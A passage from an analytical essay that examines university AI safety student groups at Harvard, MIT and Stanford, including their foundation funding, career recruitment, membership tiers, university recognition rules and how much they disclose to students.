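Kairos and an individual student also have different reasons to take the risk. Kairos assumes that a few exceptional people will do most of the good. On that assumption, it can be right to encourage 20 people to make a risky move even if only one does important work. But that person's success is little comfort to the other 19, who each have only one career. An honest adviser would tell a student how people like them had usually fared, as well as how the most successful one did.

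Early specialization carries a related risk, because the field's needs can change faster than a student can retrain. The groups at Harvard and Stanford developed when organizers wanted more alignment researchers. By April 2026, Kairos argued that the supply of researchers had improved enormously and that the biggest shortage was of generalists, meaning people who can run projects and organizations. Since then, it says, many people have begun moving from research into generalist work. A student who took machine learning classes in 2023 still has a valuable skill, but if they gave up history or economics to take them, they may now find that the field has more use for the subjects they dropped.

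The job counts don't measure distress. A student who believes that AI may kill everyone within a few years could reasonably feel frightened, and might work harder because of it. The urgency behind the quicker career changes is presumably unpleasant at times. Rose's survey included a question about whether people felt positively or negatively about each influence, but someone can be grateful to a club and still be distressed by what they learned there. Organizers could ask about distress directly, and they would need to include people who stopped coming.

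### When the job is at an AI company

Some of the careers that funders count as successes are at companies that build the most advanced AI. OpenAI was among the stronger influences in the 2020 survey, largely because some respondents worked there. Rose and Zabel weighted people's answers by the foundation's rough guess at how much good each career would do. OpenAI employees tended to get high weights and to say that their employer had increased their impact. OpenAI's results were substantially lower without the weights.

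Open Philanthropy's staff and advisers thought in 2020 that many OpenAI employees were on especially valuable paths. People who think AI companies are making the danger worse would count some of the same careers as harmful. The survey can't resolve that disagreement, because the respondents were judging their own employer and the foundation was judging people it had already picked as promising. Some OpenAI employees also left soon after the survey to found Anthropic, so not all of its staff remained confident that OpenAI was the best place for them.

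Kairos doesn't name the employers of its 80 people, so it is unclear how many work at AI companies or whether its definition of a core safety organization includes a company's safety team. A list of employers and job types would help more than a larger total, because critics of the companies would count someone who tests models at an independent nonprofit as a success, but not someone who makes a company's agents more reliable. Students choosing between these jobs would also want to know what earlier members were doing after a few years, particularly those who joined a company hoping to change it and then left.

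## Whether these are ordinary student clubs

Many students who try an AI safety group come to a few dinners, read some papers and leave before they choose an employer. Defenders of the groups say the same happens in any club, and the organizers' own descriptions give this claim some support.

Xander Davies told The Harvard Crimson in 2023 that he wanted to create "the intellectual community around AI safety research that I wish I'd had". On its *Get Involved* page, MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) asks newcomers to its reading group for "just curiosity and a willingness to engage with hard, open questions", and says it provides dinner and assigns no homework. Much of the organizers' work is routine. The duties in *MAIA Co Operations Director Role* include laying out reading packets, booking rooms and letting latecomers into the building, which requires an access card.

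On this view, a student who dislikes the first meeting has spent only two hours there and got dinner. The organizers are also open about what they think. *Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowships in Boston and Online*, an advertisement for Harvard's reading groups, calls catastrophic risk from AI one of the most important problems of our time and encourages anyone interested to apply. People who disagree can stay away, and student clubs aren't expected to argue against their own purpose. Someone has to pay for the food, and if a foundation does, students who couldn't afford to contribute can come too.

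Most clubs' expenses fit this defense fairly well. According to Open Philanthropy's *University group funding*, groups commonly asked for $2,000 to $10,000 a year for things like food, supplies, publicity and venues. Food and books made up 57 percent of the sample budget in the foundation's reply to the Post.

The Harvard and MIT budgets don't fit the description of an ordinary student club. At $20 a head, weekly dinners for a section of ten students and two facilitators would cost $1,920 over eight weeks, and 40 such sections a year would cost $76,800. The two groups together seem to have cost over $1 million a year, so most of the money must have gone to offices, retreats and other expenses.

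The defense also fits the reading groups better than what comes after them. In Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), Gabriel Wu, a Harvard undergraduate, recalls telling Naomi Bashkansky, a fellow member of the AI Safety Student Team (AISST), that he would probably go into academia. She replied that working on AI safety was "your duty as one of the few people in the world" able to make a difference. By the time of the article, Wu was the group's director and planned a career in AI safety. He told the story to show what Bashkansky was like, apparently without resentment, and friends do talk to each other this way. But few chess clubs tell members they have a duty to turn professional. Bashkansky, who became a Woman International Master in chess at 14, said she probably wouldn't have time to pursue the grandmaster title because AI safety was so urgent.

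### Four campuses compared

The Columbia column describes the effective altruism (EA) group that Dave Banerjee led, not an AI safety group.

| Feature | Stanford | Harvard | MIT | Columbia (EA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open to newcomers | Introductory event advertised to students | By application; about half accepted in past semesters | Anyone may apply; MIT students preferred | Students sign up for a course |
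| Leaders' pay | Unclear | Founder had a stipend in 2023 | Unclear | President was paid |
| Source of money | Partly Open Philanthropy; amount unclear | Mostly Open Philanthropy, through a nonprofit | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), largely through the same nonprofit | Unclear |
| University recognition | A university program sponsored a student AI safety group | Not recognized in March 2024; later status not found | Recognized | Unclear |
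| Who sets the program | Student organizers | Student organizers; the nonprofit helps run retreats | Student organizers; the nonprofit helps run retreats | Student organizers |
| Tiers of membership | Readers, then core members, in the founding plan | Readers, then members by application | Readers, then members by application | Course, then conferences and retreats for the keenest |
| Ties to employers | Careers are part of its mission | Talks and retreats with AI company staff | Talks and retreats with AI company staff | Unclear |
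| Funder named to students | Unclear | Not on its membership page | Yes, on its website | President's pay not widely known |

The membership tiers are not unusual, though they look exclusive. AI@MIT, a general club for undergraduates interested in machine intelligence, makes anyone who joins its mailing list an associate member. General members have to apply and take part in the club's work, and they get money for private projects, an alumni network and a retreat. MAIA requires more, with an application that takes about an hour and a board that checks that each applicant has finished the reading group or has similar experience before deciding. AISST also says it has "a high bar for membership", and has about 95 members from Harvard College and several graduate schools.

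Ties to employers are common too, and students often want them. Glenn Matlin, a doctoral student who belongs to Georgia Tech's AI safety group, has recruited many of its undergraduates for his own projects. He told Georgia Tech that the group is "like a third lab" to him. AISST promises connections to OpenAI, Anthropic and several research nonprofits on its application page, but its past speakers also include Harvard professors such as the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig.

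Paid student leaders are rarer, as Banerjee noticed at Columbia. The groups have become more ordinary in this respect since Open Philanthropy stopped offering undergraduates stipends in 2025.

In other ways Harvard's and MIT's groups are unusual. Members of both can use an office at any hour. MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) also gives its members computing resources and a technical course with hired teaching assistants, and accepts independent researchers who aren't students anywhere. MAIA claims more than 300 active members on its website, but its official MIT listing shows 127, so the website and the listing evidently use different definitions of membership. Most unusually, one foundation has paid for most of this at two neighboring universities through a single nonprofit.

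### Other recruiters on campus

Stanford's AI institute funds student groups in a more conventional way. It had 13 teams with 59 participants in 2025–26, according to Stanford HAI's *HAI Student Affinity Groups Take On Society’s Emerging Questions* (2026). One of them, the Cognitive Security Task Force, resembles an AI safety group in several respects. Its leaders believe personalized AI could weaken people's control over their own thoughts. They recruited more than 20 students to do research and draft policy recommendations, and held 11 seminars that drew over 300 people. Worrying about AI, inviting speakers and trying to influence policy are evidently normal activities for Stanford students.

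If the institute still offered each team $500 a term, 13 teams would have cost $19,500 over three terms. Open Philanthropy paid nearly eight times as much for one lease on the Harvard group's office. The affinity groups could also choose from a wider range of subjects, including disinformation and the place of AI in art, whereas an AI safety group's subject is already set when students join.

Investors recruit at Stanford more aggressively than any AI safety organizer does. In *Is Silicon Valley Corrupting Stanford?* (Bateman and Baker, 2026), Theo Baker, a Stanford senior who has written a book about the subject, says some venture capital firms employ older students as talent scouts to find promising freshmen and supply them with money and introductions. Some firms will fund only freshmen and sophomores. He describes a small circle that students enter mainly through referrals, and says some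 insiders count membership in the big public entrepreneurship clubs against a student.

Baker is a critic of this system, and other students might describe it more kindly. If he is broadly right, the AI safety groups are much more open. They advertise on mailing lists, publish their reading and let strangers apply. Jon Bateman, who interviewed him, added that most of his friends at Harvard Law School had arrived hoping to do work such as environmental law or public defense, but most went to large commercial firms. A student who never meets an AI safety organizer will still meet other recruiters, some with far more money.

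The Week's *Clubs and competition* reports that Microsoft has offered eligible students a free year of its AI tools and that Anthropic is helping to redesign a large computer science program around its own products. At least 16 law schools have founded AI clubs in two years.

National organizations with paid staff are also familiar on campus. The Federalist Society, Turning Point USA and InterVarsity Christian Fellowship all employ people to support student chapters. The EA movement has Nest, the Network for EA Support and Training, which works with Harvard's undergraduate EA group. Nest's co-president Sarah Bluhm told The Harvard Salient that student leaders "choose their own officers, programming, and positions". Matt Reardon, the other co-president, said Nest's staff might arrange speakers, organize the food at social events or meet interested students individually to recommend reading.

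Both descriptions could be true, but someone who books a club's speakers and suggests its books can influence it without having a vote. Steven Pinker, one of the club's faculty advisers, said its leaders did not consult him on policies or decisions, and that he would step down if he thought it was more focused on "AI doomerism" than on effective philanthropy. A professor listed on a club's website may therefore not know much about what the club does.

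Nest is also paying for casual meetups. Astral Codex Ten's *College EA Meetups Everywhere* asks for volunteers to host them and says plainly that the movement now has plenty of money and needs to find people. It asks existing groups to keep any recruitment pitch to five minutes, and invites AI safety groups to host where a college has no EA group. The blog later listed 79 meetups in 15 countries and told readers that "nobody at the door will quiz you". The meetups are recruitment, but it is hard to see how a student who has read the announcement could feel tricked.

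None of these comparisons shows that the AI safety groups are good for students. Paid scouts who pursue freshmen may be normal at Stanford, but Baker still thinks they do harm. Large law firms have recruited on campus for generations, and some of their recruits surely wish they had done something else. The groups' defenders can fairly ask why critics single them out, but a student who chose the wrong career is no better off because other recruiters are worse.

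Critics also need to show why the unusual features are a problem. An office that never closes is a luxury for a student club, but it may simply help people do research. Paying undergraduates to organize was odd, but a student who needed the money might reasonably have preferred it to working in the dining hall. These features matter most when they make members reluctant to disagree or give outsiders influence that students can't see.

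### What the universities require

MIT's rules allow student groups to take outside money. Under the MIT Association of Student Activities' *Operating Guidelines* (2026), a group needs at least ten active MIT students, who must make up at least half of its active membership. Its president, treasurer and at least half of its board must be registered MIT students. The association divides groups into "funded" and "unfunded". Despite its name, the "unfunded" category includes groups that rely on money from outside parties such as alumni and corporate donors. Groups that want to raise money by means not on the association's list must first consult the association's board.

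According to MIT's *Recognized Student Organizations*, new groups must submit a draft budget showing how they will raise and spend money, and every group must re-register each year, so university staff should know roughly where a club gets its money. But the association's definition of unfunded groups does not require them to tell members who their donors are.

MIT also says that only its students may start, organize and lead a student organization. MAIA calls the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI) its parent organization, which could conflict with that rule, depending on what CBAI does. If students choose the readings and the officers while CBAI handles the lease, the students are still leading the club. That is less clear when CBAI staff help decide who goes on a retreat.

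MIT's *SOWG Final Report* (2024), written by a university working group, recommends that when a student group is affiliated with an outside body, such as a national organization, MIT staff work with that body until it has met all the preconditions. The student association would consider recognizing the group only after that. In a progress report, MIT (2026) said it now classifies groups partly by their affiliations. So MIT can question a nonprofit like CBAI, mainly by making recognition of the club depend on the answers.

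The association otherwise has little power over the nonprofit. It can withdraw recognition from MAIA, and the club would then lose the use of MIT's name and its right to book classrooms, but CBAI could presumably keep its own staff, lease and grants. Losing recognition is a much more serious threat to a club that depends on the university for everything.

The association hears student complaints about groups, but it can't interfere with a group's purely internal functions except to make the group follow its own constitution. It probably couldn't order MAIA to invite a skeptic, for example. The mission on MAIA's official listing includes creating "an environment for research and debate" and "fostering a community of people who share the same concerns" about AI. A club can do both, but a member who doubts those concerns may find that the emphasis on sharing them gets in the way of debate.

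Harvard's position is less clear. The university had not recognized AISST when Harvard Magazine wrote about the group in March 2024, although the group's leaders hoped it soon would. The Harvard Crimson reported, in an article about a different group, that the Dean of Students Office had paused recognition of new clubs for the 2023–24 year, so AISST's status does not mean the university disapproved of it. AISST also draws members from several of Harvard's schools, so it might be better suited to recognition as a university-wide group. A committee that includes deans of students and the Provost's Office approves such groups, according to Harvard's *University Student Groups Handbook* (2025).

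An older Harvard rule could cause AISST more trouble. The Harvard Graduate School of Education told students in its 2020–21 manual that the university required each organization to "maintain local autonomy, having no institutional connection with outside organizations". If Harvard still applies that rule strictly, CBAI's role as AISST's fiscal sponsor would be hard to reconcile with it. AISST might have to separate its student activities from the nonprofit before Harvard could recognize the group.

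AISST has less reason than most clubs to hurry to get university recognition. Recognition mainly brings a club money, rooms and help with publicity, and AISST already has a donor who pays for an office. It has also worked with part of the university without being recognized. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center ran a series of events with the group in spring 2025, according to its *Student Leaders In AI* page.

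The Post named the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative as the sponsor of a student group at Stanford. The professors in charge of the initiative may oversee the group, but it is unclear whether they examined its budget or its teaching.

### What a student would need to know

University rules mostly protect the university by making sure that someone responsible is in charge of a club and its money. Students deciding whether to join need different information, and a few groups already provide some of it.

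The AI Safety Initiative Groningen, a student group in the Netherlands, has a paragraph about its funding on its *About us* page, under the heading "Important Information". The group says that Open Philanthropy funds it and that it got the money after a written application and an online interview. It also quotes the foundation's stated purpose for the grant and links to the foundation's review of its own work. MAIA names its funder and parent organization in two sentences.

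AISST lists employers, guests and the benefits of membership on its application page but doesn't mention who pays for them. Harvard Magazine's article, based partly on a visit to the office, says only that the money came from "a philanthropic donor". A student who thought to look could find the grants on the foundation's website in a few minutes, but most people don't research a club's finances.

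The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* page recommends many programs, including AISST's reading groups, CBAI's summer fellowship and SPAR. Open Philanthropy or its successor has paid for all three. The page describes most of the fellowships as "well-funded" but doesn't name the funders. A law student who doesn't know about the shared funder and hears the same advice in each program might take it as three independent opinions. The page also lists government placements and organizations with other interests, so it isn't just a list of one foundation's grantees.

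How much a group should tell students depends on what it asks of them. For a single dinner, the organizers need only include a line on the invitation naming the funder and saying that they hope some members will choose careers in AI safety. They should also tell students applying for membership or a retreat who picks the participants, whether anyone pays the organizers, and whether the group will keep notes on applicants or share an opinion of them with employers.

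When a group encourages someone to change major or leave university, the organizers owe them much more. They should say what happened to earlier members who did the same, including those who failed to find work, and whether the group's funder also pays for the job or fellowship on offer. They should also recommend a serious argument against the move, preferably by someone with no stake in the decision. Bashkansky could tell Wu about his duty over lunch without doing any of this because she was a fellow student giving her opinion, but an adviser whose salary depends on placing people in the field should do all of it.

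None of this would help much if a student never met anyone who disagreed. A freshman may know who paid for a retreat and still hesitate to argue with 30 people who all seem sure. Part of the remedy may have to come from outside the clubs. The Berkman Klein Center (2025) listed AISST in the handout for its September 2025 open house. In the same handout, the center announced new work on the tensions between people who want to speed AI up, people who worry about its safety and people who doubt the claims of both.
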